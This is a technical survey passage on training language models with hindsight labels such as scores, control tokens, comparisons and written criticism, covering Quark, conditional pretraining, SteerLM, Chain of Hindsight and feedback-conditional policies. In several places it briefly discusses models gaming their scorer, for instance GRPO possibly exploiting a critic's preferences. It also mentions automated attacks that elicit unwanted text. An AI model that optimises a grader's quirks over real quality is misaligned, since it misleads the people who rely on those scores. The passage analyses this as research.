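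On the five tasks that Ghosh and colleagues used for GCSL, the correction made almost no difference, with a median gain of 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common in the data than others, the median gain was 149%, and when they did the same with the goals, it was 62%. They suspect the standard tests were accidentally easy because the data were so evenly spread, which requests to a real chatbot are not.

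### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that searches the web or talks to a customer receives replies it does not control, which makes its results depend more on luck. A coding attempt may be labelled "finished quickly, no errors" because the agent skipped the tests and the code happened to work. An agent trained on such attempts is more likely to skip the tests when a user asks for that label.

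Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how bad this can get for an agent that takes H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. They make three assumptions:

- A fraction of at least α of the recorded attempts earned the reward that the user asks for.
- At every step, the probability that the environment departs from its usual response is at most ε.
- The agent subtracts each reward it receives from the amount still to be earned.

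The agent's average reward then falls short of the requested amount by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If ε is 0.001 and α is 0.1, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10 for ten steps, which is tolerable. For fifty steps it is 30 out of a possible 50, which is a weak guarantee. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero, and an agent asked for the highest achievable reward behaves optimally, provided some recorded attempts earned it.

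That proviso is severe for long tasks. In another of their examples everything is deterministic, yet conditioning needs about 10^(H/2) attempts to find the better opening move in a task of H steps, or ten billion attempts for twenty steps. This is because the label describes the whole attempt, and attempts that go well throughout are extremely rare. A long proof has the same difficulty, even though a single model writes all of it. If each of twenty steps is right with a probability of 0.8, only about 1% of the proofs are right throughout, and the other 99% get the same label whether they failed at the first step or the last.

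Value learners avoid this because they learn from individual steps and can combine good parts of different attempts, as in the bit-flipping example. Conditioning on reward cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose every recorded attempt from door A takes a wrong turn in the hall, while every attempt from door B crosses the same hall and turns the right way. No attempt goes from door A to the goal, so an agent starting at door A has no successful example to copy.

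Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested these limits with a simulated object moving around a plane. The reward was 1 in a central area, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere, and the data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. Almost every walk that reached the centre lost more in the ring than it gained. The agents conditioned on reward never learned to earn a positive total. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the centre, though a value learner called IQL still did better. Value learners also did better on most of the standard datasets they tried. Conditioning was competitive on a set of only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect.

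Repeating the process with fresh data helps if the environment is predictable enough. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that upside-down RL and GCSL converge to the best policy in deterministic environments. In nearly deterministic ones they come close to it, at least if the best policy is unique or the range of starting states and requests meets a certain condition. Mixing a little random choice into each new policy removes the need for either requirement. In noisier environments, however, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goal. These results assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and exact updates.

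A coding agent whose compiler gives the same message for the same program is close to the deterministic case, where the main obstacle is that complete successes are rare. People's responses are much less predictable, so when an agent negotiates with them, a single good result is weak evidence that its actions were good.

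## Scores and control tokens as labels

The simplest hindsight label is a single number or token that grades the output. It is often a control token, an extra vocabulary item reserved for such information.

The trainer still has choices to make. Suppose a model answers the question "Why is the sky blue?" with two sentences: "Air scatters blue light more than red light. Any idiot can see that." The first sentence is correct and polite, but the second is rude. This answer could receive any of the following labels.

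| Kind of label | Label for this answer | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 out of 10 | a scorer |
| Two classes | good | a score and a threshold, here 5 |
| Quantile | third group of five | scores for a pool of other outputs |
| Several attributes | correctness 4, politeness 0 | a scorer for each attribute |
| One label per sentence | good, then bad | a scorer that works on single sentences |
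| Source | written by the weaker of two models | a record of where each text came from |

Coarse labels provide many examples of each class, but they group outputs of different quality together. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, outputs labeled "good" for scoring above 5 average 7.5, while those in the top fifth average 9. A model asked for the top fifth therefore aims for higher-scoring outputs than one asked for "good", but it has fewer examples to learn from. Quantiles also depend on the rest of the pool, so if every answer in the pool is bad, the top fifth is bad too.

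The label usually comes before the text, because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A label placed after the text would teach the model to grade text, which does not by itself help it write better text.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, apply quantile labels to a model's own samples. They took the idea of putting the reward in the input from Decision Transformer, but they also collect new samples as the model improves. Their method has four steps:

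1. Sample. The model continues each training prompt, and a program scores the continuations and adds them to a pool. In the first round this is the original model, with no label in its input.
2. Rank. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into K groups of equal size. Each group has its own control token.
3. Train. The trainer draws equally from all K groups and runs SFT with each continuation's token in the input. A penalty keeps the model close to the original.
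4. Repeat. The model samples again with the top group's token in its input, and the new continuations join the pool.

At use, the input again holds the top token. Training maximises the average of

log π(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL(π₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t, r_k)),

where r_k is the token for group k, π₀ is the original model and y_<t is the text before position t. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, at every position in the text. The models are the other way round from the RLHF penalty in the last section, so the penalty is largest when the new model gives a low probability to a token that the original would often choose.

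The program re-ranks the pool in each round, so a continuation that started in the top group can drop to a lower one as better ones arrive. The top token therefore represents a higher standard as training goes on. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell in every group during training, and that at any given time each group was less toxic than the one ranked below it.

The Quark paper tested its method on GPT-2, first with prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Perspective API, Google's classifier for rude or disrespectful comments, scored the text, which was then sorted into five groups by score. In a second experiment, the model had to continue text in a positive or negative tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the score. The paper compared Quark with PPO using a KL penalty. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, so lower values usually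 mean more fluent text.

| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 samples | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, for story prompts not used in training | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity in the first toxicity test | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Aim positive: positive continuations of negative prompts | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Aim negative: positive continuations of positive prompts | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

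The same classifiers scored the text in training and in evaluation, so both PPO and Quark may have learned to improve their scores in ways that readers would not notice. Human ratings are a better check. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Compared with PPO's, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% and more toxic in 12% on the first set of prompts, and less toxic in 15% and more toxic in 8% on the story prompts. This is good evidence that Quark reduces toxicity, but weak evidence that it does so better than PPO. Quark's clearer advantages are that it needs no value function and that the raters found its text more fluent.

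The third experiment concerned repetition. When a small GPT-2 always picked the most likely next token, 69% of the two-token sequences in its output were repeats. Quark, with eight groups and a score for variety, reduced this to 40%. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reduced it to 24%, and the two methods together reduced it to 19%. The trainer can penalise repetition directly because it is visible in individual tokens, so a label is more useful for qualities that can only be scored in a finished text.

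Lu and colleagues also tested what the lower groups contribute. When they trained only on the top group, the rate of toxic continuations fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in the top group. So in this test the worse samples did not reduce toxicity, but they kept the model's writing fluent and varied. Training on the top group without any token gave a toxicity rate of 14.6%, about ten times the rate with the token. This is hard to explain, because a token that appears in every example carries no information.

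How they collected new samples mattered more. When new samples always came from the original model, the rate was 18.3%. Sampling under randomly chosen tokens also gave much worse results than sampling under the top token, which fits the advice in the last section for cases where only one result matters.

### Good and bad sentences in pretraining

Quark corrects a model that learned to write toxic text during pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the internet. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds the labels at that stage. People wrote most of this text, so they take the place of the reference model in the formula from the last section.

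A program splits each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and scores each one. It puts a "good" token before every segment whose score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. Korbak and colleagues omit the token from 1% of sentences so that the model also trains on text without it. When the trained model is used, the input begins with the "good" token, and the software prevents the model from generating the "bad" one.

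Earlier work had mostly labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling segments worked substantially better. This is plausible, since a single label for a long forum page would apply equally to one insult and a hundred harmless sentences.

They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate tasks. The first was to avoid toxic text, with scores from a classifier. The second was to avoid personal information such as names and card numbers, which a detector counted. The third was to follow the official style guide for the programming language Python, which a standard tool can check. For each task they compared labels with ordinary pretraining and four alternatives:

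- Filtering drops the documents with a low average score and repeats the remaining ones to fill the training budget.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression gives segments with higher scores more weight.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score.

The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with labels. Labels gave the lowest scores for toxicity and personal information, and filtering gave the lowest for code style. Filtering also reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks, as measured by how far the model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The two weighted methods barely reduced unwanted text, and unlikelihood training reduced it substantially only for toxicity.

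Training with labels did little harm to ability on ordinary language. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, models trained with toxicity labels averaged 71.4 and those trained with personal-information labels averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining in both cases. On coding problems, all the methods that used feedback did worse than ordinary pretraining, except that filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Labels did no better on these problems than filtering or the weighted methods.

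Korbak and colleagues then had another language model search, over ten rounds, for prompts that elicit unwanted text. For toxicity and personal information, the models trained with labels scored up to ten times lower than the ordinary ones. But their scores kept rising without levelling off, so a determined attacker could still get unwanted text out of them.

The last experiment tested the effect of introducing labels late in pretraining. The researchers trained models normally for the first 50% or 90% of pretraining and used labels for the rest. Models trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for those with labels for only the last half and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. One round of attacks raised the late-labelled model's score to a level that the fully labelled model reached only after ten rounds.

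The models that got their labels late also got far fewer of them, so this is weaker evidence for starting early than it looks. Korbak and colleagues attribute the result to the amount of feedback. Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary also made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of further training, a third of the shorter run.

### Several attributes, or only a source

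The answer about the sky was correct but rude, and an overall score of 6 shows neither fact. SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023) scores each response on several attributes, such as quality, humour and helpfulness. *HelpSteer* (2023) explains that SteerLM trains an attribute prediction model on human ratings, then uses it to label a large collection of prompts and responses. The language model is then trained with SFT on this collection, with the attribute scores in the input. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) mentions an optional last stage, which samples responses from the language model and fine-tunes it once more.

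In *HelpSteer*, a 13-billion-parameter model predicted nine attributes on a scale from 0 to 4, and a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on its labels. People therefore only have to rate enough responses to train the predictor. The responses need not come from the model being trained. Once the model is trained, the operator can ask for a combination of attribute levels, such as high correctness and little humour.

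The model may not produce the attributes the operator requests, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in SteerLM's training explicitly enforces this. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, trains the model toward the distribution from the last section, with the requested attributes as the label. The attribute prediction model supplies the probability that a given response has those attributes. The trainer samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and uses them to reduce the KL divergence between the new model and this target. The scorer therefore also helps correct how the model responds to the labels, whereas in ordinary conditional fine-tuning it is used only to write them.

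Numerical labels can also make training unstable. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports that its version of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, while a model trained on written feedback stayed close to its own. The paper's version differs from the original SteerLM, so this result is evidence about only one implementation.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts several reward scores in the prompt and uses SFT to train a single model that can respond to different balances between them. The paper reports that this takes only about 10% of the GPU hours of a multi-objective RL baseline. The balance matters because goals often conflict. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes such a conflict in image generators. When people prefer an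 image overall even though it matches the prompt less well, training on the overall preference can make the model worse at following prompts. The paper therefore labels each attribute separately as a win, tie or loss.

The source of a text is a label that takes even less work to obtain, because nobody has to score anything. *OpenChat* (2023) uses a collection that mixes conversations by a strong model with many more by a weaker one, and gives each class of source its own prompt token and a coarse reward. Its training penalty keeps the model close to a reference policy conditioned on the source, rather than to the original pretrained model.

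The last section gave the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty as π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. If every conversation from one source has the same reward, exp(r/β) is a constant and the rescaling removes it. The target under each token is then the reference policy for that source, and the reward can affect only how much each source counts in training. The label is therefore only as accurate as source is at predicting quality. Even the strong model's worst answers get the good token, and the model in training learns the strong model's style along with its accuracy.

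### Quality tags since 2025

Except for the image method, the methods above date from 2022 to 2024. More recent work has mostly returned to labels in pretraining, some of it to make training cheaper and some to make the model safer.

Early results disagree about whether quality scores speed up pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar benefit from addresses, since training on 60 billion tokens with them matched training on 100 billion without them, but it found no noticeable benefit from quality scores. Later the same year, *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores sped up pretraining as much as addresses did, while coarse scores again made no noticeable difference.

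Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, got large gains from labels with only five levels. A language model rated each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and a program turned the ratings into a label in ordinary words, from "low" to "high". In one test, they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over a set of benchmarks, against 43.1 for ordinary training on the same data mixture. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 50.2 against 35.8.

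The researchers let the ordinary model use the same labels as prompts, so the gain does not come from the wording alone. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, labelled training reached the same scores as ordinary training with as little as 36% of the computation, including the computation used to rate the documents. But without the label in the prompt, the model did about as well as the ordinary one. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to imitate its better documents when the label asks for them, without improving its default behaviour.

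The gains were much smaller in fine-tuning on curated data, averaging 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because such data varies less in quality. Their explanation is consistent with the formula for the praise rate in the last section, which implies that a label adds little when all the outputs are about equally good. For these small datasets, they also had a language model judge each document against seven others. A statistical model turned the results into scores, which they sorted by hand into the same five levels.

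Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training? (2025)* found this with artificial text from formal grammars when prompts were short. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up and then did better on the final task. A model that always sees the label in training has less need to learn to infer it. This could matter for a chatbot, whose users often type only a few words.

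### Safety tags since 2025

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tag only unsafe text. When their classifiers flag a passage, a program inserts copies of a warning token at random positions, enough to equal 5% of the passage's length in tokens.

The model acts as its own safety classifier during generation by predicting the warning token, which the operator leaves out of the input. The software keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, computes the probability that the warning token would come next in each. It discards the half for which that probability is highest and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

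The tag was one of several measures used in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and then tested how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
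| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The full method, with the tag and the guided search | 8.4% |

Removing all unsafe text made the model less safe, which supports keeping bad examples and marking them. The tag and the search together seem to account for roughly the last 12 points.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. About 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8% when the tag was there from the start, and they conclude that labels must come early. But 8% is also the figure for the full method, which includes rewritten text and refusals, so these probably account for part of the gap. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested timing more directly by varying when the safety data entered pretraining. It found that starting early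 helped, either at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

### What a single number leaves out

Scoring takes little compute. Korbak and colleagues point out that the scoring model can be much smaller than the one in training, and it has to process each text only once. Score labels are also easy to check. The trainer can sample outputs under each label, score them with the same program and see whether the scores follow the order of the labels, as they did for Quark's five groups. There is no such simple test for a label like "clear but slightly condescending".

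But this check covers only what the program measures. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the social biases of Perspective API. If that classifier rates harmless sentences about some group as toxic, training with Quark will teach the model to avoid them, and the model will still get excellent toxicity scores.

A number also leaves out the reason for the grade. A five-level label carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about a text that may be thousands of tokens long. The rude answer about the sky scored 6 out of 10, and a polite answer with a small error might score the same. A model trained with that label learns to produce both kinds of answer, and the label doesn't identify the second sentence as the reason the rude answer lost points. Cui and colleagues found that written critiques did 2.6 points better on average than other forms of feedback, and *Synthetic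 Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds written reflections to its documents where others would put a tag.

Attribute and sentence labels recover some of what is lost, but the trainer must choose the attributes before training starts. This is a minor nuisance in fine-tuning but a serious problem in pretraining, where adding an attribute later means starting again. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, try to avoid the choice by labelling almost everything. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a describable property of the text. After filtering and grouping these features, they label each stretch of roughly 256 tokens with a selection from 844 properties, each marked as present or absent.

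They also move the labels out of the text. An ordinary model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing, and its prediction is an average over the possible kinds f:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context).

Whoever writes the context controls the last factor, so a few insults in the prompt make a rude continuation more likely. When f is in the input, the model no longer has to infer it from the context. Castillo and colleagues process the labels in a separate part of the network, which influences how the model processes the text but is not influenced by the text. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than comparable open models and resisted hostile prompts that overcame other steering methods. A smaller version also outperformed a matched model without the separate part.

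Choosing settings for 844 properties is a task in itself, so Castillo and colleagues built a tool that derives them from a one-sentence description of the desired behaviour. They compared its settings with ones fitted to labelled examples of the same behaviour, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Looking up properties with descriptions similar to the request scored 0.03, and adding a trained correction raised the score to 0.41.

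## Comparisons and written criticism as labels

Castillo and colleagues needed a tool to turn a one-sentence description into settings for 844 properties. A language model can read such a description directly, so a trainer can also use the description itself as the label. The rude answer about the sky, which scored 6 out of 10, might be labeled "correct, but the second sentence is insulting".

Some comments have no obvious score. Luo and colleagues give the example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" They add that scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A model earns high scores far more often on easy sums than on hard programming problems, which skews training on a mixture of the two.

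Written labels repeat less often than scores. Quark used only five or eight tokens as labels, so the model saw each of them many times, but a particular comment may occur only once in the dataset. The model can learn from that comment only if pretraining has already taught it that phrases such as "succinct" and "to the point" mean nearly the same thing.

### A worse answer followed by a better one

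The shortest useful comment is that one answer is better than another. RLHF already relies on such comparisons, so large collections of them exist. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel put both answers into a single training sequence, each after a few words of feedback. A sequence about the sky might look like this:

| Part | Text | Carries loss |
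|---|---|---|
| Question | Why is the sky blue? | no |
| Feedback | Bad: | no |
| Worse answer | It reflects the colour of the sea. | unclear |
| Feedback | Good: | no |
| Better answer | Air scatters blue light more than red light. | yes |

Training raises the probability of tokens that carry loss and uses the other tokens only as context for what follows. The feedback words carry no loss because the trainer supplies them during training and the user supplies them afterwards. The paper is less clear about whether the worse answer carries loss. Its formula includes both answers in the loss, but Liu and colleagues also describe the method as training the model to predict the preferred output. If only the better answer carries loss, the model is never trained to write bad answers, and the worse answer is only context for writing a better one.

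To use the trained model, a user gives it the question and the word "Good:". A user who has already received a poor answer could also include that answer after "Bad:" and ask again, which would match the training sequence more closely.

A score label sets a fixed standard, but "Good:" after a worse answer means only that the next answer is better than that one. A mediocre answer after "Bad:" therefore sets a higher standard than a terrible one. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Suppose a reader always prefers C to B and B to A, and the trainer samples pairs of answers and discards those with two identical answers. If A is the worse answer in a pair, the better one is B in 75% of cases and C in 25%. If B is the worse answer, the better one is always C. With no worse answer in the input, the best prediction is the average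 over all pairs, which is 67% B and 33% C.

The two answers in a preference dataset are often very similar, so a model that can see the worse one can predict much of the better one by copying, without learning what made it better. Liu and colleagues therefore hide a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. At 5%, each token is visible 95% of the time, but a run of 20 tokens is fully visible only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). This makes copying long passages less reliable while leaving most of the worse answer readable.

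Chain of Hindsight also adds a second term to the training objective, the log-probability of ordinary text from the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on summaries and dialogue can damage skills that these datasets don't require, and the extra term keeps training the model on those skills. Quark's KL penalty has a similar purpose but compares the new model directly with the old one.

### What the raters preferred

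Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and models from Meta's OPT family on three datasets of human preferences. The answers in those datasets came from other models, so this version of the method never trains a model on its own samples. Seventy-five raters then compared outputs in pairs.

| Comparison | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the alternative | Tie |
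|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, against RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 23.9% |
| Dialogue, against RLHF | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.7% |
| Against the same method without language feedback | 15.1% | 10.6% | 74.3% |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of the comparisons with RLHF on both tasks. That is a clear preference, but the size of the gap depends partly on how well the researchers tuned RLHF, which is sensitive to its settings.

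Chain of Hindsight did worse than plain SFT at small model sizes. This fits the idea that a written label helps only a model that understands it well enough, although small models may instead have trouble with longer inputs.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to written labels, but its evidence is weak. Raters saw no difference in three quarters of the comparisons, and the paper's text gives different figures from its table. According to a March 2023 note in their code repository, the researchers simplified the feedback templates and performance stayed similar. The wording therefore seems to matter little here, and most of the advantage over RLHF probably comes from something else, perhaps from showing the model both answers. All the feedback came from preference judgements, so whatever its wording, it didn't explain why one answer was better.

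### Training on free-form criticism

Luo and colleagues use comments that do contain some reasons, and they train on the model's own answers. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. Its target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives under each comment, as derived earlier, and they approximate it in two stages. The first stage is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of samples:

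1. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight answers to each mathematics problem. It is an open model with 7 billion parameters that has had no training in following instructions.
2. The trainer drops every problem with eight right or eight wrong answers, and picks one right and one wrong answer for each of the others.
3. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a comment on each chosen answer.
4. SFT raises the probability of each answer given the problem and the comment. The comment comes before the problem, between two new tokens that mark where it begins and ends.

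The critic, GPT-5-nano, writes its "free-form criticism" under strict instructions. It first writes one to three sentences in the style of an ordinary user, saying only how that user feels about the answer. It then assesses the answer as a professional reviewer would, for correctness, rigour, completeness and clarity, and summarises its assessment in another one to three sentences. The summary may describe the answer only with adjectives and adverbs, and must not mention where the answer goes wrong. Finally, the critic gives a score from 0 to 10.

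A typical reviewer's comment is something like "correct and clear, but too long". This is closer to SteerLM's attribute scores written out in words than to an editor's notes, although the reviewer can also mention attributes nobody chose beforehand, such as superfluous code. The experiments do not test the kind of comment that would be most informative about an answer, such as "you forgot the negative root in the third line".

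It is better to keep details of a specific answer out of the label, because the comment comes before the answer in the input. A comment that mentions the answer's third line, for example, reveals part of the answer. The model could reduce its loss by looking up such details in the comment, but this would not help it in use, when nobody knows the right answer yet. A general comment reveals less and is easy for a user to write in advance.

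### Asking for praise and recording the criticism

The second stage, which Luo and colleagues call online bootstrapping, samples new answers as the model improves. They first collect a pool of positive comments from the offline stage, using the critic's scores to decide which comments count as positive. Then they repeat these steps:

1. The program draws a positive comment from the pool and puts it in the input with a problem.
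2. The model writes four answers.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a fresh comment on each answer.
4. SFT raises the probability of each answer given its fresh comment, not the praise that the model received as its condition.

Suppose the condition was "correct and clear", and the model wrote a clear answer with a wrong result. Training on that answer under "correct and clear" would teach the model to make the same mistake when asked for a correct answer. Training on it under the fresh comment instead makes it an example of a clear but wrong answer.

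Some algebra shows that all the learning in this loop comes from the fresh comments. Write c⁺ for the requested praise and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network. If the trainer kept the original praise as the label, the average update would be

Σ_y π(y | x, c⁺) ∇ log π(y | x, c⁺) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x, c⁺) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The model would be imitating its own answers exactly as often as it already gives them, so on average it would learn nothing.

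Now suppose that the critic uses only two comments, "correct" and "wrong", and that the model samples under "correct". Only the answers that earn this comment now affect the first sum. If q(y) is the chance that answer y earns it, the average update under "correct" becomes

Σ_y π(y | x, c⁺) q(y) ∇ log π(y | x, c⁺) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x, c⁺) q(y).

The right-hand side is the gradient of the praise rate. So the first update after sampling is an ordinary RL update with a reward of 1 for praise and 0 otherwise, even though the trainer only runs SFT. The wrong answers get their own label.

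Real comments match the requested praise less closely. GPT-5-nano almost never repeats it word for word, so training on "succinct and logically sound" has to carry over to "accurate, clear and concise". The update then depends on how similarly the network treats the two phrases, which can't be calculated from a formula.

### Results on reasoning problems

Luo and colleagues compared their method with filtered fine-tuning and with GRPO, a widely used RL method for reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. It then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. In these experiments, the scores came from GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the comments.

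One set of experiments covered mathematics and another covered questions from many subjects. The mathematics models were also tested on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The first column below is an average over five benchmarks, and the second is an average over three.

| | Mathematics | General reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
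| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| The same, with the online loop | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

The offline stage alone did slightly worse than filtered fine-tuning in both sets of experiments. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise, since their method learns from every comment while filtering keeps only correct answers. These results are no evidence that the wrong answers helped.

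The loop accounted for 9.9 of the 11.7 points gained in mathematics. This makes it hard to say how much the written labels contributed, because GRPO also trains on fresh samples and gained almost as much from the same starting point. The tables don't include the obvious control, which would repeat filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples in the same way. If that run also reached about 38, the comments would have added nothing to accuracy.

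The lead over GRPO in mathematics is too small to be meaningful. Two of the five benchmarks are editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Solving one more problem raises the score on that edition by 3.3 points and the overall average by about 0.7, more than twice the gap between the methods. The order also varies by benchmark. The feedback-conditional policy scored 25.0 on AIME 2024 against GRPO's 20.0, but 7.5 against 13.3 on AIME 2025.

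On general reasoning, the loop beat plain GRPO by almost four points but matched GRPO run after filtered fine-tuning. The second comparison is fairer because both methods then have an offline stage. Across the whole table, the loop seems about as good as GRPO, which is notable for a method whose only training step is SFT.

Luo and colleagues also tracked the scores GPT-5-nano gave during training. Both methods reached their highest accuracy within about 30 steps, but GRPO's scores went on to exceed those of the feedback-conditional policy. They interpret this as GRPO exploiting the scorer's preferences while their method avoided it. That may be right, but the score also covers rigour and clarity, which a test of the final answer doesn't measure, so GRPO's answers may have been better explained. Human readers would have to compare the solutions to settle this.

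The main results also don't show whether the model can combine comments in new ways, as Luo and colleagues hope it can. At test time, the program drew its praise from the same pool as in the online loop, so every condition was a comment that some answer had received, not a new combination. In a separate test, the researchers showed that the model responds to what the comment says, and that a scathing comment makes it much less accurate.

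### Where correctness enters the data

Luo and colleagues say that their method works without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. This is true of the training step, which treats every comment the same way. But the experiments use all three when preparing the data:

- To select one right and one wrong answer per problem, the trainer must already know which answers are right. Discarding problems with eight right or eight wrong answers is filtering too.
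- The critic's prompt includes the correct final answer, so its verdict on correctness comes from an answer key, not from its own mathematical ability.
- The pool of praise depends on the critic's scores.

The comparison with GRPO is still fair in this respect, since GRPO's scores came from the same critic with the same answer key. But the result is limited evidence about tasks without an answer key, which are the main reason for wanting written feedback. A critic that has to judge a proof or a legal argument by itself will sometimes praise a wrong one, and the model would then learn to produce answers that persuade the critic.

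The result for ordinary users' comments has the same limitation. With only the user-style comments, accuracy in mathematics was 32.8, compared with 35.3 for the reviewer's style under the same settings and 27.0 for the base model. It is encouraging that comments as vague as "You are a genius!" can be this useful, but the simulated user had read the correct answer before reacting. Real users often don't know the answer, and many will be pleased with a wrong one that sounds confident.

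A further set of tests shows how sensitive the method is to settings that have nothing to do with the comments:

| Change to the online loop | Average in mathematics |
|---|---|
| None (512 problems per round, one update) | 35.3 |
| User-style comments | 32.8 |
| 2,048 problems per round, four updates | 38.7 |
| Smaller batches of 256 | 37.7 |
| A different way of averaging the loss over tokens | 36.0 |
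| Different praise for each of the four answers | 34.1 |
| Different problems from those in the offline stage | 34.3 |

The headline figure of 38.7 is the best of these seven results. Changing only the number of updates per round made a difference of 3.4 points, about ten times the method's lead over GRPO. The table includes only variants of the feedback-conditional policy, so it does not show how much GRPO would have gained from similar tuning. Several of the smaller differences amount to only one or two AIME problems.

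The change to the loss corrects a length bias. By default, each token in the batch has equal weight, so a long answer influences the update more than a short one. Luo and colleagues point out that such biases matter because SFT on the model's own samples is equivalent to RL in which every answer has the same advantage. They instead sum the loss over each answer's tokens and then average over answers, which improved the result by 0.7 points.

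### Shrinking answers

The comments caused a far more serious problem with length. Reviewers like concise solutions, so many positive comments contain words such as "concise" or "succinct". When Luo and colleagues conditioned the model on these in the online loop, its answers became shorter and shorter and the training loss became unstable.

They suspect a feedback loop. The model writes a short answer when asked for a concise one, and the critic praises it for being concise without specifying how short is too short. SFT then makes short answers more likely when the model is conditioned on that praise, so the next samples are even shorter.

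The formula for repeated rounds shows how this can damage accuracy even if the critic is always truthful. Suppose a model writes long, medium and short solutions equally often:

| Solution | Tokens | Chance of being correct | Chance of "concise" | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 600 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 400 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Short | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the critic judges correctness and length independently. If the trainer always asks for "correct and concise", each round multiplies the share of each kind of solution by its figure in that column.

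| Rounds | Average tokens | Correct | Correct and concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 67% | 32% |
| 1 | 340 | 62% | 37% |
| 2 | 299 | 59% | 39% |
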